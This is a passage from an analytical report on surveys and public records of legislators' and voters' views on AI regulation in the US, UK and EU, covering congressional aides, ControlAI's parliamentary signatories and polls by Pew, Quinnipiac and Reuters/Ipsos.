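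Punchbowl News and LSG asked about narrower AI measures later. The April 2026 figures come from Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026).

| Aides who thought passage likely | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI regulation in 2023 (asked in 2023) | 13% | 16% | 11% |
| Preemption of state AI rules in 2026 (asked in November 2025) | 25% | 11% | 38% |
| Federal AI framework before January 2027 (asked in April 2026) | 11% | 5% | 18% |

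Aides thought other technology bills were much more likely to pass. In April 2026, 43% expected protections for children online to pass, and 37% expected a law on the structure of cryptocurrency markets. General pessimism about Congress therefore does not fully explain the low figure for an AI framework.

The samples are small. Punchbowl News and LSG surveyed 85 aides in November 2025, which gives a margin of error of about 11 points. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2024) lists 148 respondents for June 2024, and the slides from 2023 and April 2026 give no sample size. The 27-point gap between the parties on preemption is still too large to attribute to chance. Republican aides may have known more about their leaders' plans, or they may have expected the outcome their party wanted.

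The aides' doubts about AI legislation have held up so far. Congress passed no general AI regulation in 2023 and had not enacted a federal framework by early December 2026. But some of their other forecasts were wrong. In 2023, 92% of aides in a Punchbowl News and LSG survey thought a government shutdown was likely before January 2024, and none happened. In November 2025, 90% expected Republicans to control the Senate after the 2026 elections, but Democrats won control. Aides know the current schedule and their leaders' priorities well, but they seem no better than other people at predicting how these will change.

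Low expectations may also make AI bills less likely to pass. A legislative director who gives a bill a one in ten chance has good reason to work on something else, which leaves fewer people to advance it.

### Federal policymakers' priorities and sources of advice

The public-affairs firm Penta Group ran a far larger survey, with 2,060 respondents, between February 3 and April 20, 2026. When respondents picked the three areas that most needed additional federal regulation, AI came first with 51%, ahead of cryptocurrencies and digital assets with 34% and healthcare costs with 27%, according to Penta's *What June 2 Tells Us About AI in the Next Congress* (2026).

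This result is evidence of AI's salience only relative to other subjects for new regulation. A respondent could rank AI first among those subjects and still care more about taxes, immigration or a government shutdown.

Axios' *AI use surges among policymakers* reported that 27% of Penta's respondents said AI informs their perspective on a topic, up from 17% in 2025, putting it level with sources such as experts and web searches. Six in ten used AI at least once a day. Their most common uses were background research on policies (42%) and writing or editing documents (40%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to use it daily (69% to 57%), and Democrats were more likely to avoid it in their daily work (13% to 5%).

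Some of the people who will write the rules for AI companies are therefore doing their research with those companies' products. Penta did not publish evidence on whether using these products makes them more or less favorable to regulation. The party that uses the tools more also leans toward lighter rules, but it already did so before ChatGPT.

It is unclear how many of the 2,060 people work in Congress. Penta's chart describes them as policymakers and senior staff in Congress, the administration and federal agencies, along with "key opinion formers". Axios' newsletter *AI+ Government*, reporting the same data, calls them all senior staffers. Congress has only 535 voting members, so legislators must be a minority, and the figures could mostly reflect the views of agency officials.

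Penta acknowledges that a survey of current officeholders cannot reveal the next Congress's views, so it scored 161 candidates in the June 2, 2026 primaries, using their websites, press coverage and social media. The scale ran from −100, for shutting AI down, to +100, for unleashing it. Democrats averaged −31 and Republicans +34. Penta then simulated the elections 10,000 times and found that the likely winners averaged −15. That average depends heavily on which states voted that day, since 111 of the candidates were Democrats and 67 of those were in California. The simulations account for uncertainty about who wins but not for errors in the scores.

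None of these surveys covers the most severe risks in any depth, but *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* (Mauro, 2026) summarizes one that does. Between April 30 and July 15, 2026, the Institute for Security and Technology, a research organization, questioned 111 people, including former under secretaries, retired generals and people from the executive and legislative branches. More than half said that the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, was at or above the level they considered acceptable, and 70% thought that AI already meaningfully increases the risk of biological weapons development.

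The institute sought out people with relevant experience, and 93% of them had worked on AI policy in some form. Their answers are informative about officials who advise on AI and security, but not about Congress as a whole, where most members handle AI as one of dozens of subjects.

### Evidence from the European Union

Research on members of the European Parliament (MEPs) relies on what they said in public. *Navigating the AI frontier* (Chiappetta, 2023) analyzed the transcripts of two hearings that the Parliament's special committee on AI held in September and November 2021. The hearings involved 24 MEPs and lasted 3.3 hours in total. Chiappetta sorted their statements into themes, mainly risk, bias and regulation.

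The MEPs generally saw AI as both a risk and a source of innovation. They agreed that AI systems can discriminate, although one member, Kosma Złotowski, questioned whether a decision based on objective, well-structured data should count as discrimination. Chiappetta found broad support for government regulation and for human oversight of high-risk systems. The MEPs had not settled who should be accountable when a system causes harm, or what words such as "fairness" should mean in law.

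Chiappetta also concluded that the MEPs' understanding of AI was limited and that some thought of it as sentient. The claim about sentience goes further than the evidence. One of the main examples is a question from Gilles Lebreton, who asked whether AI had become capable of creating its own selection criteria and so its own bias. Machine-learning systems do derive criteria from data without anyone writing those criteria down, so the question doesn't imply a belief in sentience.

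Counts of supporters based on such hearings may be misleading. Chiappetta notes that party politics shapes the questions MEPs ask, and members of a special committee on AI are likely to be more interested in the subject than their colleagues. The European Commission had also proposed the AI Act in April 2021, months before both hearings, so the MEPs' support for regulation is poor evidence that opinion in the Parliament led to the proposal.

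A second study included policymakers from the Commission and the Parliament. For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) ran a Policy Delphi, in which a panel of experts answers questions over several rounds to bring out their disagreements. They invited 203 people in April 2024, and 29 took part in at least one of two rounds. Five policymakers answered in each round, alongside academics, people from think tanks and campaign groups, and one or two people from industry.

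Unlike most polls, the first round included separate questions about whether an outcome was desirable and whether it was likely. Most of the panel (86%) considered robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade desirable, but only 28% thought it likely. Nearly half wanted severe safety restrictions on ever larger models, but 82% thought such restrictions unlikely or were neutral about their likelihood. Asking only about desirability would have made both ideas look far more feasible than the panel believed they were.

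In the second round, 80% of the panel disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. The panel also supported more enforcement capacity, with 84% rating money and staff for enforcing the AI Act as important.

The main results pool all the groups, so they show almost nothing about the five policymakers. About four people did not reject self-regulation, so at least one of the five policymakers must have rejected it. The published percentage can't establish anything more about officials in Brussels.

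### Countries outside these surveys

The polls by Appraise, Capitol Pulse, Punchbowl News and Penta cover only Britain and the United States, and the two European studies concern EU institutions rather than national parliaments.

The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the international organization of national parliaments, tracks AI policy in 37 of them, according to Digital Watch's *Open Forum #17 AI Regulation Insights From Parliaments* (2025). This work can show which parliaments are acting on AI, but it isn't a survey of their members. At a forum it held in June 2025, legislators from Egypt, Uruguay and the European Parliament described different approaches. Such speakers are usually the members most involved in AI, so their speeches are a poor guide to the views of the colleagues whose votes they would need.

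## What legislators say about AI on the record

Researchers can also study legislators' positions by collecting their speeches, press statements, hearing questions and sponsored bills, sorting these into categories under written rules, and counting the members in each. Political scientists call this coding. Members can't decline to take part, as they can with a survey, and every position comes with a name and a date, so anyone can compare it with the member's later votes. But legislators choose when to speak and to whom, and those who rarely mention AI leave little to code.

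### The NOTUS database

In June 2026 Anusha Mathur, an editor at the Washington news outlet NOTUS, published results from a database of public statements and proposed bills on AI, covering as many members of Congress as possible. Mathur usually classed members as critical if they had sponsored safeguards or made skeptical remarks, and as positive if they had argued for deregulation to advance AI. Members in between counted as mixed. Mathur had enough material to classify 256 members, or 48% of Congress, although the published party totals (134 Democrats, 118 Republicans and three independents) add up to 255.

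| Public position on AI, 2026 | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Generally critical | Nearly 60% | Under 15% |
| Generally positive | Under 15% | Nearly 70% |
| Mixed (the remainder) | Over 25% | Over 15% |

About 80 Democrats were therefore critical and about 80 Republicans positive, together roughly 30% of the 535 members of Congress. The rest either fell into another group or had said too little to be classified. If members with strong opinions are more likely to speak up, Congress as a whole is less divided than the database.

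The categories also measure attitudes to AI rather than to AI oversight. Mathur's example of a positive record is an article by Senator Mike Lee, a Utah Republican, who wanted easier permits for AI infrastructure. A senator who wants power lines built faster could still vote for outside audits. No Republican Mathur spoke to opposed all regulation, so the figure of nearly 70% is not a count of votes against oversight.

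Mathur sorted the members alone and called the method inherently subjective. A single coder who knows each member's party may also read the same ambiguous remark as critical from a Democrat and positive from a Republican. As a check, Mathur emailed the members to ask whether they agreed with their category. Ten gave interviews and 38 sent statements, so about 19% of the members in the database responded.

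Press aides for many Democratic offices called, emailed and texted to object that "critical" was too simple a label, and Mathur ended up with a dozen fewer Democrats in that group. Before these objections, about 69% of Democrats had counted as critical, almost the same as the share of Republicans who counted as positive. Representative Dave Min of California was one of the Democrats who left the critical group. At a roundtable earlier in the year, he had said of AI's effects, "I fear that we're going to have a revolution on our hands." After being emailed about the classification, he sent a statement that praised AI's "tremendous innovation" but still mentioned safety and jobs. Only one Democrat classed as positive objected, and the only Republican office to object wanted a more positive rating.

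The replies are weak evidence that the first classification was wrong, because press aides protect a member's reputation. These Democrats may have mixed views, or they may not want to look hostile to a growing industry. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Mathur that AI interests were spending heavily on the 2026 elections. Whatever the reason, about one in eight of the Democrats first classed as critical moved out of that category after a single email from a reporter, so some may also drop their criticism if lobbyists press them.

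### Coding by language model

A second attempt to classify members of Congress by their statements on AI found a different pattern. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used one language model to search the web for every member's statements and another to score them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can match people across most mental tasks. The search found no substantial quotes on AI from 151 members. Among the rest, those who took AGI seriously were spread across the ideological range, but those most worried about a risk to humanity were mostly Democrats.

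The post names 21 members who take AGI seriously: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent. It describes seven of them, six of whom are Republicans, as wholly or mostly concerned with losing a race to China. Members of both parties can therefore agree that AI will be extremely powerful but draw opposite conclusions about whether to slow it down. The writer found few errors in the quotes but described the scores as noisy, so the list is better evidence than small differences between the parties' scores.

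Some partisanship in the record has little to do with AI. Using transcripts of congressional hearings on many subjects, *C-QUERI* (2025) found subtle differences in the content of Democrats' and Republicans' questions, even with the names of committee members and witnesses removed. A study of AI hearings alone would probably find a party divide too, but that divide could reflect how the parties usually question witnesses rather than a dispute about AI.

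The most carefully coded study, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (Chueri and Törnberg, 2026), covers a narrower subject, AI and work, in 33 national parliaments. It used a language model to find and classify speeches on that subject among about 1.5 million speeches from January 2023 to April 2026. The model was not given the speaker's party. The model and a human coder agreed on whether a speech was relevant in 97.8% of the 538 speeches used for comparison.

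The share of speeches that mention AI is also a rough indicator of salience, which most surveys of officials do not measure. The first search, which used a broad list of AI and automation terms, matched 1.06% of speeches in 2023 and 1.70% in early 2026. Legislators' attention to AI grew, but nearly all their speeches were still about other subjects.

When legislators discussed AI and work, they more often wanted to promote the technology than restrain it. Of the policy responses that Chueri and Törnberg counted, 55.2% involved adoption and investment and 21.8% involved regulation or restriction. A questionnaire that asks only about regulation would not measure this preference, since a legislator can support both promotion and regulation. Conservative, liberal and radical-right parties mostly described AI as an opportunity, while the radical left described it as a threat in about nine out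 of ten speeches that took a view. Social democrats described it in both ways at similar rates.

Parties in government were more favorable to AI than opposition parties, even after Chueri and Törnberg controlled for ideology, country and year. They did not test whether taking office changes what politicians say. If it does, an opposition party's speeches will overstate how much it would regulate AI once in power.

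### ControlAI's signatories in Britain

Legislators also go on record when they sign someone else's statement. ControlAI is a nonprofit that wants to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. In December 2024 it began contacting British politicians, briefing them one at a time and asking them to sign. By May 5, 2026, it had 125 signatories, according to lgonza and a co-author, in *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*

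The statement opens by noting that Nobel laureates, AI scientists and company heads have called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then says that superintelligent systems would compromise national and global security, and asks the government to keep its promise of binding regulation for the most powerful AI. A politician who doubts that AI could cause extinction can accept the opening, since it only reports what others have said.

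Of the 125 signatories, 93 sit at Westminster, split almost equally between the two chambers, so about 46 are MPs, roughly 7% of the House of Commons. The other 32 signatories belong to devolved legislatures, such as the Scottish Parliament, and have no vote at Westminster.

MPs and peers can sign ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* by sending "a quick email", after which their names and faces appear as supporters. Signing doesn't commit them to a particular bill or vote, but lgonza and a co-author rate the request as fairly demanding because signers publicly support contested rules on a technical subject.

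Signing is politically riskier for some supporters than for others. Members of the Lords don't face voters. A Labour MP who signs is repeating a promise from the party's manifesto, but is also implying that Labour ministers have failed to keep it. Serving ministers would have to contradict government policy to sign, so their absence from the list is not evidence of what they think. One supporter, Viscount Camrose, was minister for AI in the Conservative government that left AI to existing regulators. After leaving office, he was free to ask for binding rules.

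The signatories are also a selected group, because ControlAI decided whom to approach and politicians decided whether to meet its staff. Of the politicians it briefed who didn't already support the campaign, 48.5% signed. The rate would probably be lower across Parliament, since people who accept a meeting about AI risk are likely to be more receptive than those who ignore the invitation. The 7% of MPs who signed is a minimum for public support in the Commons, because ControlAI never briefed some of the other 93%.

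lgonza and the co-author calculate that ControlAI recruited about 94 legislators a year with roughly three staff working on Parliament, and conclude that this was among the fastest of nine British campaigns they compared. Both belong to Torchbearer Community, which some ControlAI staff founded, and ControlAI commented on their draft. They disclose this and publish their figures, which makes it possible to check the comparison.

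ControlAI's closest match on speed is the People's Pledge, a 2011 campaign for a referendum on European Union membership, which signed up 87 MPs in about a year. But ControlAI's rate includes peers and devolved legislators. It recruited only about 35 MPs a year, well under half the rate of the People's Pledge. ControlAI was faster than Zero Hour, a climate campaign that counted both MPs and peers, recruiting about 70 Westminster politicians a year to Zero Hour's 45. Its speed is impressive for a small group that began with no parliamentary contacts, but it is not exceptional.

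The evidence of an effect on policy is weaker. lgonza and the co-author credit the campaign with two debates in the House of Lords and an amendment, drafted with ControlAI's input, that would let ministers shut down AI systems in an emergency. They acknowledge that signatures are not policy and that some signers might have reached the same view without a briefing. Only 11 MPs co-sponsored the amendment, so at least three quarters of the MPs who signed the statement did not, though some may never have been asked.

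ControlAI did better in September 2026, when more than 70 MPs and peers signed a letter asking Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support a bill that would ban superintelligence (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). That is about three quarters of the number at Westminster who had signed the milder statement by May, though they may not all be the same people. The letter is better evidence of conviction because it names a bill that the government opposes. But Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that bills from individual members very rarely become law, so the signers had little reason to expect the ban to take effect.

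Signers also have different aims. Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads the effort in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that success would mean serious investment in British AI and formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails. Another signer might want rules and no new investment. Like a survey percentage, a list of names doesn't show such differences.

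Few British MPs publicly support binding rules on AI, but those who do come from different parties. In the anonymous 2023 poll, almost no MPs trusted existing regulators to handle AI. Yet three years later, when the House had many new members, only about 7% of MPs had signed a statement asking for something stronger. This suggests that many MPs who doubt the current arrangements see no reason to campaign against them.

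### Public positions and anonymous answers

In the United States, public positions look more partisan than most survey answers given without names attached.

| Source | Position | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey of state legislators, 2021–22 | AI's risks are a major concern | 76% | 70% | 6 points |
| Capitol Pulse survey of congressional aides | Look first to government, not industry, for AI regulation | 96% | 77% | 19 points |
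| Survey of state legislators, 2021–22 | Government should regulate AI formally | 67% | 38% | 29 points |
| Poll of Ohio legislators, 2026 | The federal government should regulate AI | 73% | 28% | 45 points |
| Public record of Congress, 2026 | Critical of AI | Nearly 60% | Under 15% | About 45 points |

One explanation is party discipline. A Republican who privately favors oversight may have reason to keep quiet in public. Congress's recent history fits this account. In 2024 the 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans on a House task force all signed on to 85 recommendations on AI. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told Mathur that President Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". If party discipline is the main cause, Congress may have members who support AI oversight and would say so once their leaders allowed it.

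The other explanation is that most survey questions are too vague to divide the parties. A Democrat who wants licensing and a Republican who wants a voluntary code can both say that AI's risks are a major concern. In that case there is no hidden majority, and members would disagree in private as well as in public about a bill that names a regulator and a penalty.

The table gives more support to the second explanation. The gap is 6 points on a general question about risk but 45 points on which government should regulate, even though the legislators' names were not published. The anonymous Ohio legislators were about as divided as members of Congress are on the record. The comparison is only suggestive, because the surveys involved different people, years and questions, and the Ohio sample was tiny.

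Party discipline is also a poor explanation for what Democrats did after Mathur's emails, since the dozen who changed position moved toward the center and away from most of their party. Discipline clearly matters on some votes, as the Senate's 2025 vote on tariffs showed. But party leaders can also change what members sincerely believe, and then anonymous answers would become partisan too. To separate these effects, researchers would need to ask the same legislators the same specific question both privately and on the record, which none of these studies did.

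### The House leaders in September 2026

Party leaders' statements matter more than most because leaders influence the legislative timetable. In mid-September 2026, after people inside AI companies warned publicly that AI could threaten humanity, the two House leaders took opposite positions. NPR's *Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (2026) quoted Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, on the companies: "They don't need the government to tell them to slow it down." Johnson also rejected a moratorium, arguing that the United States would lose its lead over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately" to slow AI development.

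Their disagreement was about slowing AI down, a more drastic step than auditing it. It is unclear from Johnson's remarks how the Speaker would treat a bill that required audits but let development continue, though he also warned against smothering innovation with burdensome rules in a CNN interview reported by Solender.

Other politicians were less predictable. Trump's adviser Steve Bannon and Senator Sanders called for restrictions on AI at the same Washington event. Representatives Russell Fry, a Republican, and Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, were founding a caucus for small AI businesses. The caucus planned to work on a federal framework.

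Johnson's statement was the better guide to what would happen that autumn because, as Speaker, he could keep a bill off the floor. Jeffries could demand immediate action without having to schedule a vote, and NPR reported that Democrats seemed ready to wait for the new Congress, in which they expected to control at least one chamber. According to Solender, Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had already privately urged party leaders to create a bipartisan select committee on AI if the party won.

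## Public polls on AI risk, regulation and trust in regulators

Two weeks after the leaders of the US House took opposite sides on slowing AI down, Quinnipiac University Poll published *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which gave American adults four options for what AI companies in the United States should do. 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and another 47% wanted them to slow down. The combined 77% were closer to Hakeem Jeffries's position than to Speaker Johnson's.

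Public polls usually measure opinion more reliably than surveys of officials do, because pollsters can find thousands of people and question them again a few months later. But public opinion affects lawmaking only through elections, so it matters both how many people want AI oversight and how many would change their vote over it.

### Concern about AI in 25 countries

The widest comparison is Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI*, which covers 28,333 adults in 24 countries. Pew, a nonpartisan organization funded mostly by the Pew Charitable Trusts, interviewed them between January and April 2025, by phone in most of the richer countries and in person in most of the poorer ones. In June 2025, Pew asked 5,023 adults in the United States about their feelings toward AI.

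Across the 25 countries Pew surveyed, a median of 34% of people said the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, 42% equally concerned and excited, and 16% more excited than concerned.

About half of adults in the United States, Italy, Australia, Brazil and Greece were mainly concerned about AI, compared with only 16% in South Korea. No more than 30% were mainly excited in any country. Some of these opinions rest on little information, because only 14% of adults in India and 12% in Kenya had heard a lot about AI, compared with around half in Japan, Germany, France and the United States.

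A newer international poll suggests that opinion of AI has worsened in the West. *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, an article in The Next Web, reports on a survey of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries by Public First, a London consultancy. In the United States, positive feelings about AI far outweighed negative ones two years earlier, but now barely do. Among Britons aged 18 to 24, the surplus of positive over negative feelings fell from 62% in 2023 to 46% in 2026. People in Asia and in emerging markets remained much more optimistic.

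Young Americans seem to have changed most. In 2025, Pew found that younger adults were generally more enthusiastic about AI than older ones. In its 2026 annual survey with Bentley University, Gallup found that American attitudes toward AI had become less favorable after two years of improvement, especially among young adults. By October 2026, 65% of Americans under 30 called AI bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and over, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Young people vote less often than older people, which reduces the immediate effect of this shift on legislators.

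### What Americans want the government to do

Supporters of AI regulation outnumbered opponents in nearly every American poll on the subject in 2025 and 2026. The size of the majority depends on the alternative to regulation offered in the question.

In a spring poll, YouGov (2026) found that about three quarters of people want more AI regulation when the question mentions no tradeoff or particular rule. Reuters and Ipsos later asked registered voters about stricter government regulation, and International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reported large majorities in favor in both parties. That poll took six days and ended on October 5, according to a Chinese-language summary, yam News' *美國選民憂 AI 威脅，近六成批川普與國會未嚴肅看待* (2026).

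Around the same time, AP-NORC (2026), a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago, asked about the pace of AI development in a poll the partners funded themselves. Napolitan News Service (2026), which publishes pollster Scott Rasmussen's surveys, asked voters to weigh regulation against the risk of losing to China.

| Poll | Dates and respondents | Question | Result |
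|---|---|---|---|
| Napolitan News Service | March 9–10, 2026; 1,000 registered voters | Which is the bigger risk: letting companies develop AI with limited regulation, or strict rules that might let a country like China take the lead? | 43% limited regulation, 33% strict rules, 23% not sure |
| YouGov | March 31–April 2, 2026; 1,099 adult citizens | "Overall, do you think that artificial intelligence (AI) should be…?" | 48% much more regulated, 27% somewhat more |
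| AP-NORC | September 24–28, 2026; 2,140 adults | Views on the pace of AI development | 64% too fast |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Published September 30, 2026; adults | Should AI developers have to meet independent safety standards, even if that slows development? | 86% support, 9% oppose |
| Reuters/Ipsos | September 30–October 5, 2026; registered voters | Support for stricter government regulation of AI | 80% of Democrats, 61% of Republicans |

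The AP-NORC result on pace comes from Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). The poll has a margin of error of 2.9 points. A simple random sample of the same size, 2,140 people, would have a margin of about 2.1 points, but adjusting the answers to match the adult population makes them less precise, so the poll is about as precise as a simple random sample of 1,100. Sampling error can't account for majorities this large.

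Quinnipiac's question on safety standards is the closest of the five to the invented audit bill. It described a requirement rather than a voluntary code and mentioned a drawback, slower development. It left out who would set the standards and what would happen to a company that failed them, the details that divide legislators. Quinnipiac also found that 91% of adults thought it important for the country to establish guardrails for AI, but guardrails, like the "careful management" that 96% of state legislators favored, could include even the White House's voluntary pact.

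When Rasmussen asked voters to weigh regulation against losing to China, the lead for regulation shrank to ten points. Nearly a quarter had no opinion. Limited regulation was the bigger danger for 48% of Republicans and 42% of Democrats, a difference that could be due to chance in a poll of 1,000 people.

But mentioning China doesn't always reduce support for caution. Balara (2025), in *Voters say go slow on AI development*, reported that 80% of registered voters in a Fox News poll preferred careful development to manage the risks, and 20% preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries such as China. Fox News offered "careful" development as the alternative, while Rasmussen offered "strict" regulations. Many voters apparently want caution but are less sure about strict government rules. Wording affects the results so much that no single percentage here should be treated as the level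 of public support.

Most voters remained dissatisfied with the federal government's response to AI risks after the White House pact. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, which began the day after President Trump met AI executives at the White House on September 29, 57% of voters thought the administration was not taking AI's risks seriously enough, or at all, and 54% thought the same of Congress. About a third of Republicans shared the criticism of the administration, yam News reported. In an earlier Reuters/Ipsos poll, covered in International Business Times' *Americans Are Growing More Worried About AI* (2026), nearly three in four Americans thought technology companies were doing too little to prevent harm.

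Reuters and Ipsos also asked about government regulation in August 2025, when 68% of adults wanted the government to regulate AI to ensure public safety and 61% wanted it to do so for economic stability, according to Ipsos' *Most Americans support government regulation of AI* (2025). Voters in October 2026 answered a different question, so the two polls can't show whether support has grown. The polls can be compared on letting the government use AI to choose military targets, which 49% opposed in 2025 and 57% opposed in 2026.

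### Polls by groups that want regulation

Advocacy groups also commission polls, usually on more specific proposals than news organizations ask about. The results tend to favor the group's cause, partly because the group chooses what to ask and which results to publicize.

The AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, polled American voters on June 10 and 11, 2026, and published the results in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Voters chose between mandatory safety and security standards and a series of alternatives. Mandatory standards won every time, and having no regulation always lost. Preemption of state AI laws was the least popular proposal tested. The institute called the partisan differences negligible.

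Asking voters to choose between two policies is a better test than asking whether they agree with one, because they can't simply agree with everything. But they still read only a short description of each option and hear no opposing arguments. A conjoint study in seven countries and a survey in Maryland examined specific measures more closely.

In January 2026 the AI Policy Institute surveyed 2,830 likely voters in contested House districts through online panels. Its *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* reports that in contested Senate races, 55% of voters were more concerned about AI's risks and 19% were more excited about its growth. Legislators in close races have the most reason to notice such numbers, but they can't tell from voters' concern alone which bill to support.

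The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, published a survey in October 2025 in which nearly three quarters of American adults supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI. Just under two thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove it safe (Future of Life Institute, 2025). In Quinnipiac's poll, only 30% chose to stop development, but that poll also offered the milder option of slowing down, which many people who would otherwise accept a pause probably prefer.

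In July 2026, Baeza Garcia's *Survey shows bipartisan support for federal AI safety regulations* reported strong support in both parties for a federal agency to regulate AI and for a government-designed test to hold developers accountable. State legislators had split over a similar idea in 2021–22, when Republicans were 31 points less likely than Democrats to support building up government expertise in AI. Republican voters may be more open to a new agency than those legislators were, but they may also not have considered its budget, as legislators have to.

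### British opinion

In Britain, majorities on both the left and the right say laws on AI would make them more comfortable with its use. Sippy, Margetts and colleagues (2025), in *BSA 42*, a report for the social research organization NatCen, analyzed a survey of its Opinion Panel. The researchers, from the Alan Turing Institute, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the University of Oxford, asked "What would make you more comfortable with AI technologies being used?" and let people choose any number of eight measures.

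In the survey, 72% of respondents chose laws and regulations that prohibit certain uses and guide the rest, up from 62% in 2023. Support was 76% among the most left-wing third of the sample and 70% among the most right-wing third, about 1,080 people each. Income and digital skills were more closely related to people's answers than their politics were.

The left and right differed more about particular uses of AI. Subtracting people's concern about each use from the benefit they saw in it gave a score from −3 to +3. Facial recognition by the police scored 0.8 on the left and 1.5 on the right, and using AI to decide who qualifies for welfare scored −0.6 and 0.2 respectively. American state legislators also divided by party over AI in policing, so the sharpest arguments in both countries may be about how government uses AI.

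The question measured comfort rather than demand. Someone can feel that a law would be reassuring without wanting Parliament to spend time on one. A YouGov poll of 2,344 British adults on January 16 and 17, 2025, asked about laws directly, although ControlAI, the group that recruits politicians to its campaign against superintelligence, paid for it. As Perrigo (2025), in *The British Public Wants Stricter AI Rules Than Its Government Does*, reported, these were the shares in favor of each measure:

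| Measure | Support among British adults |
|---|---|
| Developers must prove that their systems are safe before release | 87% |
| A ban on developing AI that can escape its environment | 75% |
| Legal powers for the UK's AI Safety Institute to act as a regulator | 74% |
| A ban on AI that can make itself smarter or more powerful | 63% |
| A ban on developing "smarter-than-human" AI | 60% |

Support was lower for measures that would ban a whole kind of AI than for proof of safety, so respondents distinguished between proposals. The 74% is notable because Labour promised before the 2024 election to put the institute into law, and because the measure is the least radical in the table apart from proof of safety. Nearly two years after the election, ministers had still not introduced the bill.

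### Whom people trust to regulate AI

Pew Research Center's 2025 survey is also the main international source on trust in regulators. Pew asked people whether they trusted each of four possible regulators, including their own country, to regulate AI effectively. The U.S. figures, published in *Trust in the EU, U.S. and China to regulate use of AI*, come from 3,605 adults surveyed in March 2025.

| Regulator | Trust it, median of 25 countries | Trust it, Americans |
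|---|---|---|
| Their own country | 55% | 44% |
| The European Union | 53% | 43% |
| The United States | 37% | 44% |
| China | 27% | 13% |

Trust in one's own country to regulate AI ranged from 89% in India to 22% in Greece. Inside the EU, about seven in ten Germans and Dutch people trusted the Union to regulate AI, compared with about four in ten Greeks and Italians. Americans trusted the EU about as much as the United States. Pew found that trust mostly follows people's general opinion of each power. In Poland, for example, 61% of those with a favorable view of the EU trusted it on AI, compared with 17% of those with an unfavorable view. Americans' trust in the EU may therefore not reflect approval of its comprehensive AI law, which has no US equivalent.

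Among Americans, 47% did not trust their country to regulate AI effectively, while 44% did. Republicans and Republican leaners were more trusting (54%) than Democrats and Democratic leaners (36%), even though Democratic voters are more likely to want regulation. The most likely reason for this gap is that a Republican had just become president. Pew found that supporters of governing parties were also more trusting in many other countries, so the American gap could well reverse under a Democratic president.

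Stanford University's AI Index 2026 reports that 31% of Americans trust their government on AI, 13 points below Pew's figure. The number probably comes from the AI Monitor, a yearly online Ipsos survey in about 30 countries that asks whether people trust their government to regulate AI responsibly. Pew's approach would produce a higher result because its question named "the U.S." rather than the government, which can bring to mind courts, agencies and states as well as the president, and because it counted people who had only "some" trust. The samples also differ, since Pew recruits its panel by random sampling of home addresses. If the AI Monitor is the source, the gap is not evidence that trust fell between the two surveys.

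People who worry about AI also tend to trust regulators less. Pew found that in Greece, 62% of those mainly excited about AI trusted the EU to regulate it, compared with 30% of those mainly concerned. The pattern was similar for the other regulators Pew asked about. This complicates the politics of oversight, because the people most likely to support it may doubt that a new regulator would work, and some may prefer a ban.

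Polls show less trust in companies than in governments. Quinnipiac found that 24% of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies and 45% had none. In the British poll for ControlAI, 9% trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest when they discuss regulation. When the Future of Life Institute asked Americans in its survey who should decide how advanced AI develops, technology companies came fourth, behind international scientific organizations, national regulators and independent scientific organizations.

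Many people would still give companies a part in writing the rules. Gallup found that 97% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and security. The government should create them according to 54%, and 53% thought companies should work together on a shared set, so some people wanted both. Only 16% would let each company write its own. More people (72%) agreed that independent experts should test AI systems for safety. This is encouraging for an audit requirement, since independent testing doesn't depend on people's confidence in a government department.

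Most voters in both parties favor stricter AI rules (80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans), but Democrats cannot assume that calling for such rules would win the argument. *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI* (Rothschild, 2026) reports that a September 2026 New York Times/Siena poll gave Republicans a small lead over Democrats as the party voters trust more to handle AI. This was the poll's only favorable result for Republicans.

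### How much AI matters to voters

*Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the economy and living costs were well ahead of AI among voters' concerns in an AP-NORC survey just before the November 2026 midterm elections. Similarly, *Exit polls of 2026 voters find Democrats had edge* (Knox, 2026) reports that voters in NBC's exit polls were most concerned about economics.

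In the AP's poll of voters, about four in ten named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, and about three in ten named the state of democracy, according to PBS News' *The economy and the state of democracy are voters’ top issues* (2026). At most, roughly three in ten could have named AI, and that group would also have included voters who named immigration, health care, crime or foreign policy.

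Commenting on the Reuters/Ipsos results, former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo said AI was important but not the issue most Americans care about most, and he thought it should not be, yam News reported.

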